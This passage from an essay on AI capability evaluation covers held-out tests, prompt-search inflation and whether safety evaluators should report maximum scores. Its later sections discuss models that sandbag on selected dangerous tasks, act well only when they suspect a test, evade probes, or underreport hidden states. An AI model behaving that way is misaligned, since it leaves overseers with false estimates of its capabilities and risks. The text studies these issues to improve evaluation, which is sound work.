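The ceilings are themselves best-of-protocol scores, since Aali and colleagues took the highest test result from five methods. The automatic searches used separate training questions, but the final choice between methods did not. The case for taking a maximum is also weaker because all three reversals in the table appear under the single prompt that asks for reasoning. Across all the models and benchmarks, that prompt averaged 68.5% and the automatic searches 68.6%, so further searching added almost nothing once the prompt allowed the models to reason. An evaluator could have avoided most of the distortion by fixing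 that prompt in advance for every model, without taking the highest of several scores.

### A test for deciding which score is wrong

An evaluator who has a low score and a high score for the same capability can compare them as follows.

1. Read a random sample of failures from both protocols. Look for crashes, cut-off replies, refusals and correct answers that the rule rejected. Repair these faults and run the affected tasks again. If the low score rises to about the level of the high one, the low score was the artifact.
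2. Read a random sample of successes from both protocols, and run negative controls under each. Look for leaked answers, shortcuts and lenient scoring. If removing false successes brings the high score down to about the level of the low one, the high score was the artifact.
3. Test both protocols on new items. If the gap disappears, it was mostly luck.
4. If a clear gap remains, treat both scores as real and publish them with their protocols.

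In the invented search over 12 protocols, the second step would identify the published 88% as an artifact, because the keyword rule also counted most of the negative controls as successes. Under the grading rule, "List any contradictions in this report" scored 66% and "Summarise this report" only 15%. If the failures turn out to be accurate summaries that leave out the contradiction, both scores are correct, because the model can usually find a contradiction when asked for one but seldom mentions it otherwise.

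## What must a held-out test of a protocol hold out?

A held-out test checks a result against something that played no part in producing it. A search for the best protocol uses a set of items, a pool of protocols and a detection rule, and each can inflate the score in its own way.

| Source of inflation | Test that exposes it | Sign of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | Same protocol, new items | The winning protocol scores lower |
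| Protocol spread | New protocols | Most of them score well below the winner |
| Lenient detection rule | Negative controls | The rule counts successes where none are possible |

Most researchers who run a held-out test change only the items. They run the winning prompt on questions not used in the search and publish the second score. This removes the winner's curse, but it keeps the prompt, scaffold and detection rule that the search selected. As in the earlier worked example, a fragile capability's score may barely fall on such a retest and still be far above its typical level.

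The other two tests can also miss problems. If the rule is lenient, new protocols may all score well and seem to confirm the result. Clean negative controls show that the successes are real under one prompt, but not that they would occur under another.

### Holding out items

In the experiment behind *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, GPT-4.1 solved 80% of ten planning tasks with one of two prompts and 30% with the other. The essay gives no scores on other tasks, so the 50-point gap could be luck, a real difference between the prompts, or both. The essay's first remedy is to adjust prompts on a separate validation set.

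Government institutes now recommend the same separation. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises splitting a benchmark into three sets with no items in common. Evaluators try out ideas by hand on an exploratory set of two to five items, then adjust prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items. The remaining 20% to 30% form the evaluation set, which they should not look at until they have finished tuning.

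On a benchmark of 100 items, this leaves 20 to 30 items for the final score. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 8 to 10 percentage points, so the evaluator has replaced a biased estimate with a very imprecise one. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

For more detail on the split, the guide refers readers to the UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol. The institute's checklist includes establishing an appropriate baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis and running a pilot study. A baseline matters because a new scaffold's gain means little if the evaluator spent weeks tuning the scaffold and no time tuning the alternative. A pilot can reveal a broken tool or a faulty grader while they are still easy to fix, but its items then belong in the tuning set. The checklist also covers data leakage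 and differences between development and test data.

Researchers who follow the same checklist search widely, because they are meant to try every prompt technique that could improve performance. Leaked test items can do more damage as the number of attempts grows. Researchers at the institute share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Outside readers could use those results too, because they show how many attempts failed in the search for a maximum score.

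Even a clean test on new items doesn't show how good a prompt readers would find by searching themselves. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examined this problem when researchers were claiming that models could learn a task from a handful of examples, although many had chosen their prompts using far more examples than the model saw. The paper tested nine models on 41 kinds of factual question, with up to 16 prompts for each, and selected a prompt using only five labelled examples. The selected prompts closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and for most model sizes they beat the average only about 56% of the time. The models are old, but it still matters that a retest measures how well the published prompt works, while a reader who needs a prompt for a different task may have too little data to find one as good.

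### Choosing and scoring with one pool: SIREN

A single split wastes items, and its result depends partly on which items happen to fall in the evaluation set. SIREN, a method that Xu and colleagues introduced in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* in May 2026, reduces both problems by splitting the same pool many times. (This is a different group from the one that developed RULER.)

SIREN begins after the search, when the evaluator freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of items that the search did not use. She randomly divides the pool into two halves, scores every shortlisted prompt on one half, and gives more weight to prompts with higher scores. She then scores the prompts on the other half and takes the weighted average of those scores. She repeats this with new random halves, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results to get SIREN's estimate. Within a split,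 no item affects both the weights and the scores being averaged.

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new pool of items. Each item affects the weights when it is in the choosing half and the score when it is in the scoring half. SIREN calculates each item's combined effect, then multiplies these effects by random numbers and adds them up, repeating this 2,000 times. The variation in the totals determines the width of the interval. In one test this took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 milliseconds for resampling the items and repeating all the splits.

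Using gradual weights instead of picking a single winner in each split makes the intervals more reliable. Xu and colleagues simulated two prompts of nearly equal quality. When the method picked a single winner, its 95% intervals contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time, because a few items could change the winner and the bootstrap did not account for this variation. With gradual weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. In another simulation, with 500 items and equally good prompts, reporting the highest score overstated performance by 1.5 points with 3 prompts and by 4.0 points with 50.

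### What SIREN changed on MMLU-Pro

Xu and colleagues then tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro. Random search left a shortlist of ten prompts, and DSPy, a tool that writes and tests prompts automatically, left a shortlist of six. They ran each method on each model at four computing budgets, which gave 44 results for every combination of subject and search method. The table shows how far three ways of reporting differed, on average, from a common reference value.

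| Subject and search method (difference in points) | Highest score on the whole pool | Winner chosen on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The choice of method often changed the conclusion about whether the tuned system beat the default prompt. The highest score led to the same conclusion as the reference in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN did in 167. For example, Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default prompt. After a DSPy search with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, its highest score was 21.4%, which suggests a gain of 1.8 points. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, a slight loss.

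Most of this difference comes from comparing one prompt's score with something close to the average of the shortlist, rather than from the winner's curse. SIREN's weights were almost equal in these experiments. Under its formula, two prompts that scored 40% and 30% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the estimate would be close to their plain average. The reference applied the same weighting to 100,000 random splits of the same answers, so SIREN's close agreement with it is unsurprising.

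The middle column of the table helps separate the two effects. Its scores come from picking a single winner on one half of the items and scoring it on the other, repeated ten times, so luck on the choosing half cannot raise the score. Averaged over the four rows, the difference from the reference falls from 1.85 points to 1.04. The winner's curse therefore accounts for less than half of the original difference, and probably for less than the full 0.8-point drop, because choosing on fewer items also leads to slightly worse choices. For Yi-1.5, the same method gave 21.1%. A user who adopted the winning prompt could still expect to beat the default by about 1.5 points, while one who picked almost at random from the shortlist could not.

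Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reference mixes estimation errors with differences between reporting rules. When they compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about whether tuning helped in 165 of 176 cases. These experiments give little reason to prefer SIREN for estimating the winner's score when the pool has over a thousand questions and the shortlist has ten prompts or fewer. An evaluator who wants that score could weight the leader much more heavily, but this would move her back towards the abrupt choices that made the intervals unreliable.

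SIREN's guarantees take the finished search and the frozen shortlist as given. They also assume that the items are independent draws from the population of interest, that the pool is large, and that the weights change smoothly with the scores. The interval describes how the estimate would vary with different items, but not how it would change if the evaluator ran the search again and got a different shortlist, or if a reader used a prompt outside the shortlist.

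### Holding out protocols

Testing whether a result extends to other protocols requires protocols that the evaluator did not search. She could proceed as follows.

1. Define the population of protocols in writing. It might be every prompt that a competent user would write to request the task, combined with every scaffold in common use.
2. Group the protocols into families. Paraphrases of one prompt belong together, as do scaffolds built from the same code.
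3. Assign whole families at random to a search part and a held-out part, and split the items as well.
4. Fix the detection rule at a stated false positive rate.
5. Search the first part as thoroughly as the budget allows, keeping a record of every protocol tried.
6. Freeze the winner. Score it and all the held-out protocols once on new items, run negative controls under each, and publish every score.

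The search may uncover faults unrelated to wording, such as a limit that cuts off long replies. The evaluator should fix these in every protocol before the final test, or the held-out protocols will score low for a reason she already knows. She should not copy instructions she adjusted for the winning prompt into other protocols. If she rewrites a held-out protocol after seeing its score, it becomes part of the search and she needs a new held-out protocol.

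An invented example shows why families must stay together. Suppose true scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between families and 5 between paraphrases in a family. An evaluator searches five families of five paraphrases each, with enough items to make noise negligible. The winner will score about 73% on average. New paraphrases from the winning family will average about 66%, so a test that holds out only paraphrases will measure an inflation of about 7 points. New families will average 50%, so a test that holds out whole families will find the full 23 points by which the winner overstates typical performance.

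*Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* relays a suggestion to have a language model paraphrase the published prompt and to report the paraphrases' scores too. This takes little effort and would expose a prompt that depends on one lucky phrase. But as the example shows, it can miss most of the spread in scores.

For the same reason, an evaluator gains little information about the population by writing more versions of the same few prompts. With 30 held-out protocols, the standard error of their average is 5.8 points if they come from six families of five, but 2.7 points if each comes from a different family.

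She can also hold out one part of a protocol at a time. If the search produced a new scaffold, she can run it with held-out prompts to see whether it helps in general or only with the prompt she tuned alongside it. She can test the winning prompt on a model left out of the search, which would reveal differences between models like those Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found.

### Fixing the detection rule before the search

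If the evaluator can change the detection rule during the search, the search will select for lenient rules. She can prevent this by choosing an acceptable false positive rate first and setting the rule to match. Suppose a grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 100, and she wants a rate of 5%. She grades 200 negative controls and sets the threshold so that only ten exceed it. Real successes don't influence the threshold, so she cannot tune it to produce a high result.

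The controls must resemble the positive cases in everything except the capability. Devbunova's probe looked almost perfect or almost useless, depending on whether the controls shared the format of the tests. The number of controls also matters, because with 200 of them, a nominal false-positive rate of 5% could really be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. To show that the rate is below about 1%, the evaluator needs roughly 300 controls with no false positives.

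A rule that is strict under one prompt may be lenient under another, as Llama-3.3-70B's false reports of injections showed. The evaluator should measure the false positive rate again under every protocol, including the held-out ones. With a graded score, she can set a separate threshold for each protocol, as long as she uses only controls to set it. A yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust, so she has to publish the false positive rate beside the success rate or subtract it.

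The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar distinction for model comparisons. It says scoring should always be the same, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. That sample should include answers produced by held-out protocols, because a grader may be less accurate on styles of answer that did not appear during tuning.

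### Which statistic to publish

After such a test, the evaluator has a score for the winner and a set of scores for the held-out protocols. She could summarise them in several ways.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, measured on new items | What can a user achieve with this exact protocol? | Rises with the number of protocols tried |
| Mean | What would a protocol drawn from the population score on average? | Can hide separate groups of high and low scores |
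| Quantile | What score does a given share of protocols fall below? | Extreme quantiles require many protocols |
| Full distribution | All of the above, for the protocols tested | Expensive to estimate |
| Number of protocols tried | How much selection lies behind the maximum? | Near-duplicates make the number misleading |

As a search grows, the expected maximum true score rises, while a high quantile of the population stays the same. Suppose true scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points. The best of ten protocols has an expected true score of 73%, and the best of 100 has one of 88%. The 95% quantile is 75% in both cases because it depends only on the population of protocols. Two laboratories with different budgets could compare quantiles fairly if they used the same population, but comparing their maxima would favour the one that had searched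 more.

A mean can be a score that no protocol produces. On one of Magnini and colleagues' tasks, for example, a model's average fell in the wide gap between the scores of two groups of templates. A reader needs to know which group a prompt falls into, and only the individual scores show that there are two groups.

The most useful short report would therefore give the winning protocol's score on new items, the mean and range of the held-out protocols' scores, the number of protocols and families tried, and the false positive rate. Readers who can copy the winning protocol can use the first figure, while others can use the held-out scores. Publishing the item-by-item results takes almost no extra work and lets readers calculate other statistics.

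### Estimating a whole distribution cheaply

Measuring the full distribution takes many answers because the model has to answer every item under every protocol. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval in 2024 to reduce how many answers are needed when the protocols differ in their prompts. Running 100 templates on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take 1.4 million answers. PromptEval estimates the distribution from about 28,000, as many as two ordinary evaluations would take.

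PromptEval spreads these answers evenly, so each template gets about 280 questions. It then fits a statistical model from educational testing, because scoring each template only on its own questions would give a standard error of about 3 points and make the distribution look too wide. In the model's basic form, every template has a quality, every question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. The model predicts the missing answers, and each template's score combines the observed and predicted answers.

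Maia Polo and colleagues suggest treating the resulting 50% quantile as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get. These interpretations depend on the templates resembling what such people would write, and a pool of 100 templates that one research group generated may not include an expert's best prompt or a beginner's worst.

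The model also assumes that a better template is better on every question. If one template helps with algebra and hurts with history, a single quality figure cannot represent both effects. This could affect predictions for individual subjects more than predictions of the average over a large mixed benchmark.

According to Xu and colleagues, *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many rewordings an evaluator must test to get a reliable result. Xu and colleagues also used PromptEval to estimate the best prompt's score on the mathematics shortlists from DSPy. The estimates averaged about 8 points below their reference with 5% of the answers, and about 5 points below with 10%. A shortlist of six prompts gives PromptEval far fewer answers to learn from than a pool of 100, so this was a harsh test. Still, it shows that an evaluator shouldn't assume a small fraction of the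 answers is enough for every pool.

### Small pools, arbitrary populations and costly runs

Some capabilities have only a few dozen suitable items, too few to divide into tuning and evaluation sets. Repeated splitting uses the items more efficiently, but their small number still limits how much the test can show. Statistical models can help a little more. NIST, the US standards institute, tested 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and found that mixed models, which estimate item difficulty and separate the sources of variation, measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. If the pool is very small, the evaluator may do better to choose one sensible protocol in advance and use every item to test it.

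The population of protocols is harder to define because no list of all reasonable prompts exists. An evaluator can lower the held-out average by including prompts that nobody would use, or raise it by including only prompts similar to the one that scored best. Noël's reversed trends show how much can depend on this choice. Sampling prompts from real users, or asking people outside the project to write them, would make the population less arbitrary, though the evaluator would still have to decide which users count. At a minimum, she should define the population before seeing any scores and publish the held-out protocols so that others can object to them.

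Run time is the main obstacle for agents, because one attempt at one task may take hours. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) proved in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that the number of tests needed to estimate a model's results in every test environment grows in proportion to the number of environments, if nothing is known about how those results are related. Finding only the worst result takes no fewer tests in general. If each scaffold is treated as an environment, estimating the scores of 20 scaffolds to within 5 points could take nearly 400 runs each, or about 7,700 in total.

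Estimating the average over scaffolds takes far fewer runs. Suppose an evaluator can do 200 runs, true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across scaffolds, and the model passes about half of the tasks. If she runs 4 scaffolds on 50 tasks each, the standard error of the average is about 8 points. If she runs 20 scaffolds on 10 different tasks each, it falls to about 5. She learns very little about any single scaffold, and setting up 20 of them takes work that the calculation ignores, but she gets a better estimate of how the model would score with an unfamiliar scaffold.

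Neither design can show that a capability is present or absent under every protocol. Wu and colleagues proved that for rule-like abilities, such as adding any two numbers correctly, a model's failures may all lie in a small set of cases that the evaluator did not test. A finite number of tests cannot generally rule this out without further knowledge of how the model works. A held-out test can support a claim about average performance over a stated population of protocols, but a claim about all protocols needs a different kind of evidence.

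## Does caution about safety justify reporting the maximum?

A safety evaluator may care less about a model's typical performance than about wrongly concluding that it lacks a dangerous capability. If overestimating a capability does much less harm than underestimating it, she has a reason to publish the highest score she can find, even if she knows that most protocols give a lower one.

### The case for the maximum

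Suppose an evaluation tests whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the score is too high, the developer may add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release. If it is too low, the developer may release a model that helps someone kill many people, and cannot take it back if the weights are public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practices among leading AI developers, applies this reasoning to choosing which models to examine more closely. Developers may prefer to select too many, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests.

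People who want to misuse a model also search for the best protocol. If a prompt fails, they can try another, so an average that includes the failed prompts understates what they can achieve. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject expertise and access to computing power. A skilled evaluator's high score is a better guide to what the most capable of them can achieve than a typical user's score.

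Evaluators also have less time than users. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy. In an October 2024 entry, it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late and found that the extra time improved elicitation. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing. Users face no such deadline, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that elicitation techniques often improve rapidly after a model's release.

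Better techniques can produce very large gains. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The model exploited 5% of the flaws in the original evaluation. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt. With several attempts it reached 100%, though that figure reflects the extra attempts as well as the scaffold. A developer who had set its safeguards by the original score would have badly underestimated the model.

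Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success proves a model can do at least that much, whereas a failure is only weak evidence that it can't. A higher score is then a better lower bound on the model's capability. METR's instruction to use the best-performing version of a model or scaffold follows the same logic. But the argument holds only if the detection rule has no false positives. It also treats the maximum as a lower bound, while a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound.

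### Human adversaries and deployment inputs

Whether the maximum can serve as a ceiling depends on what might draw the capability out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to establish an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or further training the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to establish an upper limit on how dangerous the behaviour triggered by something in the model's ordinary inputs could be.

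For human adversaries, the evaluator assembles a red team to play the attackers. The limit holds if the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are individually more skilled. They could not match the entire open-source community, but they can keep up with the terrorists by reading the same published research. Taking the maximum makes sense here because the red team imitates attackers, who keep whatever works best.

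The limit may no longer hold as scaffolds and training methods improve. Redwood Research suggests that developers forecast these improvements or repeat the evaluation periodically. Repeating it helps only while the developer still controls the model. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot remove other people's copies, even if a later evaluation reveals a danger.

With ordinary inputs, the problem is that the model may underperform in the evaluation for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may sandbag, have an aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate a human approach that suits it poorly. If it underperforms on every prompt the evaluator tries, even the highest score will understate its ability.

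Redwood Research considers two remedies. The evaluator can prompt a version of the model trained only to be helpful, without the usual refusals, or she can train the model directly on the dangerous task. The first remedy works for habits that also appear during the helpfulness training, because that training tends to remove them. Both remedies might fail if a model sandbags on only a few strategically important tasks. Suppose the evaluator trains the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five, one of which is secretly cooperating with other AI systems. A low score on that task could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it sandbags only there and the training didn't change that behaviour.

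The number of inputs also matters. Suppose one ordinary input in 10,000 unlocks a dangerous behaviour. An evaluator who tries ten ordinary inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but it will occur about 100 times in a service that receives a million. The evaluator needs to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, and she can learn almost nothing about that from the highest of ten scores.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that behavioural evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because no principled method shows when elicitation is complete. Redwood Research is more hopeful and treats the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question. The two positions are closer on human misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess this risk if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, but they think current evaluations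 very probably fall short. They are much more pessimistic about a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

### How much protection does the best of ten provide?

The comparison between evaluators and attackers has a simple mathematical form. Suppose an evaluator tries K protocols and attackers later try N new ones. Assume that the protocols are exchangeable, which means that knowing who tried a protocol says nothing about how well it will score. Assume also that there are no ties. The best of all N + K protocols is then equally likely to be any of them, and N of them belong to the attackers. The probability that the attackers find a higher score than the evaluator did is therefore

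N / (N + K).

For a single new protocol, this is 1 / (K + 1).

| New protocols tried by attackers | Chance of beating the evaluator's best of ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/11, or 9% |
| 10 | 10/20, or 50% |
| 100 | 100/110, or 91% |

Reporting the maximum protects well against one attempt but hardly at all against a long search. The 100 attempts can also come from different people. If 100 people try one protocol each, each has only a 9% chance of beating the evaluator, but the chance that at least one does is still 91%. To keep that chance at 5%, the evaluator would have to try 19 protocols for every one that attackers try, or 1,900 in this case.

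These probabilities are the same for fragile and robust capabilities, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Fragility determines how far ahead the attackers get. For the fragile capability in the earlier example, the best of 100 protocols is expected to score about 15 points higher than the best of ten. For the robust one, the expected difference is about 2 points.

Real searches are seldom exchangeable. Evaluators may have an advantage because they can use models with fewer safety restrictions or train a model for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if someone steals the weights. Attackers can also start from published protocols and use techniques that did not exist at the time of the evaluation. An evaluator's ten protocols also give less protection than the formula suggests if they are paraphrases of one prompt and attackers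 try something quite different.

Developers can sometimes measure the relative strength of two searches. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties held on its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October.

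The comparison was about jailbreaks rather than capability scores, and Anthropic itself judged the result. But it did address whether the internal search was at least as strong as the external one, which human-bounding elicitation depends on. The result supports a claim about attackers who resemble the participants, but a state with a large specialist team could search harder. Anthropic set the goal partly to prepare for such attackers.

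### The maximum as a safety margin

If an evaluator publishes the maximum as a precaution, her safety margin is the gap between the maximum and typical performance. The size of that gap depends on how fragile the capability is and how hard she searched, not on how much harm the capability could do. In the fragile example, the best of ten protocols has an expected true score 23 points above the average, whether the capability is designing a nerve agent or solving crosswords. For the robust capability, the margin is 3 points, even if a miss would do far more harm.

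A defender of the maximum can fairly reply that fragile capabilities deserve a wider margin, because attackers gain more by searching over them. But the margin also depends on how many protocols the evaluator tries, and it is smallest when she has tried few, which is when she needs it most. If she tries only two, she gets a margin of about 8 points on the fragile capability, and attackers who try 100 can expect to score 29 points higher than she did. If she tries ten, her margin is 23 points and the attackers' expected lead is 15.

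Maxima are also hard to compare between models and dates when search effort differs. A laboratory that searches less will appear to have safer models, so a rule that relies on maxima gives developers a reason to search less.

One remedy is to give every model the same search. The Frontier Model Forum recommends applying prompting techniques consistently when developers compare a new model with an earlier one. This makes the comparison fairer, but a fixed search may miss the protocol that suits the new model best. A developer could publish both results, using the fixed search to track changes over time and an unrestricted one to look for dangerous capabilities.

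False alarms can also do harm. Safeguards can block legitimate biologists and security researchers, and delays can be expensive. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision precautionary and said that no incident or well-founded concern had caused it. The delay was therefore not a response to an inflated score, but it gives an idea of how much a precaution can disrupt a developer's work.

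Even so, a delay of some weeks is worth accepting if it prevents a catastrophe, so a single false alarm is a weak objection to reporting the maximum. Repeated false alarms are more damaging, because if maxima put nearly every model above a danger threshold, the threshold no longer helps a developer decide which models need the strongest safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly advises evaluators to avoid overestimating risk by ignoring limitations that adversaries are unlikely to overcome, as well as underestimating what motivated adversaries could do.

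### A calibrated estimate with a separate margin

An evaluator can be cautious without publishing a biased score. She estimates the probability that the dangerous capability is within reach, and the developer then decides how high a probability to tolerate. Her estimates are calibrated if events she gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time.

Let M be the cost of missing the capability, F the cost of a false alarm and p the probability that the capability is present. If the precaution works, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is better when

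p > F / (M + F).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once p exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Higher stakes therefore lower the threshold for action without changing the estimate of the capability.

To apply the rule, the evaluator must state what she expects attackers to do. The next table uses the two invented capabilities from earlier, each measured with ten protocols on 200 items. The fragile capability would be dangerous at a score above 80%, and the robust one at a score above 55%. In this example, attackers try ten new protocols, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

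| | Fragile capability | Robust capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score and standard deviation | 50%, 15 points | 50%, 2 points |
| Danger threshold | 80% | 55% |
| Evaluator's expected highest score | 73.7% | 56.3% |
| Chance that attackers truly exceed the threshold | 21% | 6% |
| Decision if the developer relies on the highest score | Do nothing | Act |
| Decision under the 10% rule | Act | Do nothing |

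Reporting the maximum leads to the wrong decision in both columns. It misses the fragile capability's danger, because trying ten more protocols could easily turn up a better one. It also raises a false alarm about the robust capability, because most of the gap between that capability's maximum and average scores is luck.

The decision depends heavily on how many protocols attackers are assumed to try. If they try 100 instead of ten, the chances rise to 90% and 46%, and the rule calls for action in both cases. Testing ten protocols also gives the evaluator only a rough estimate of the average and the spread, and her probability should reflect that uncertainty. The calculation isn't easy, and people will disagree about how much harm each kind of mistake would do. But a reader who thinks that attackers will search longer, or that a miss would be worse, can change that number and see whether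 the decision changes. With a published maximum, the reader can't tell how much caution is already built into the score.

Some margins cover errors that the number of protocols doesn't account for. Redwood Research accepts that elicitation may leave some underperformance if a safety margin covers it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for later improvements in technique, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. These margins also work better when the evaluator states them separately, because she can then revise them as techniques change without altering the original measurement.

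Current frameworks mostly describe elicitation in general terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) sets no specific rule for it and promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. The first version called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, but the 2024 version replaced these figures with a requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound and plans frequent cheap evaluations with occasional rigorous ones (the lower-bound passage is quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which the European Commission describes as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, covers general-purpose models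 with systemic risk. It says providers will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with less advanced ones. METR's 2025 outline of a safety framework keyed to the code lists state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins as separate items.

OpenAI has openly applied a safety margin. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* links the framework's two capability thresholds, High and Critical, to specific operational commitments. In February 2026, the company treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Readers can therefore distinguish the decision to apply the High safeguards from a claim that the model had definitely reached that level. Publishing a higher score instead would have hidden this difference.

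The company used similar language about a later model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary, but cited it as one reason for urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment. This wording shows which way OpenAI was being cautious, but not by how much. "Cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 5% or 60%, and a reader would need to know which to apply the 10% rule.

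In February 2026, Anthropic kept its estimate of a model's capabilities separate from its decision about precautions. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, at which its policy then required a detailed case about the risks of misaligned goals. But it acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

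### When a higher score is less cautious

The scores discussed so far measure danger. When a score measures the protection provided by a safety tool, such as a probe that monitors a model, overstating it can lead developers to trust a tool that does not work well enough. Evaluation awareness scores can measure either danger or protection.

When treated as a hazard, evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, so the error to fear is underestimating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

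For example, suppose a model suspects a test in 800 of 1,000 runs and always behaves well when it does. In the other 200 runs it behaves badly 10% of the time, the same rate as in real use. The evaluator sees 20 bad runs in 1,000, or 2%. If she knows that the model suspected a test in 80% of runs, she can divide 2% by the remaining 20% and recover the true rate of 10%. If she thinks it suspected a test in only 20% of runs, she gets 2.5% and underestimates the rate by a factor of four. If she thinks it did so in 90% of runs, she gets 20%, which is too high but leads to extra caution.

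Now suppose she uses a probe to remove the runs in which the model suspected a test, and judges the model's behaviour from the rest. The probe's developers searched over layers, prompts and thresholds and advertised the best result, a true positive rate of 95% with a false positive rate of 5%. On her runs, the true positive rate is only 60%. The probe removes 480 of the 800 suspicious runs and 10 of the other 200, leaving 510 runs, of which 19 are bad. If she trusts the advertised rates, she will believe that only about 24 of the remaining runs are suspicious and estimate the model's rate of bad behaviour at 3.9%. The true rate is still 10%, and her estimate is too low because 320 suspicious runs remain in her sample.

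She could not tell from the total number of flagged runs that anything was wrong. The probe flagged 490, and she would expect that many from a probe with the advertised rates if the model had suspected a test in about 489 runs. She would need runs in which she already knew whether the model suspected a test, which are hard to obtain. A probe that mainly detects format, like Devbunova's standard one, could raise false alarms as well as miss tests.

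The same inflated maximum could make someone assessing the hazard more careful and someone choosing a monitor less careful, so reporting it is not cautious for both. A calibrated estimate lets each reader add a margin in the direction their use requires.

Self-reports raise the same problem if developers rely on them for safety. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being in some hidden state, and it reports the state 20% of the time when the state is present and never when it is absent. If the model reports nothing, the probability that the state is present falls only from 50% to 44%. A developer who believed that the model reported such states 80% of the time would calculate a probability of 17%, and might stop looking. The 20% figure matches Claude Opus 4.1's detection rate for injected concepts under Lindsey's best settings, so the rate under other conditions could be lower.

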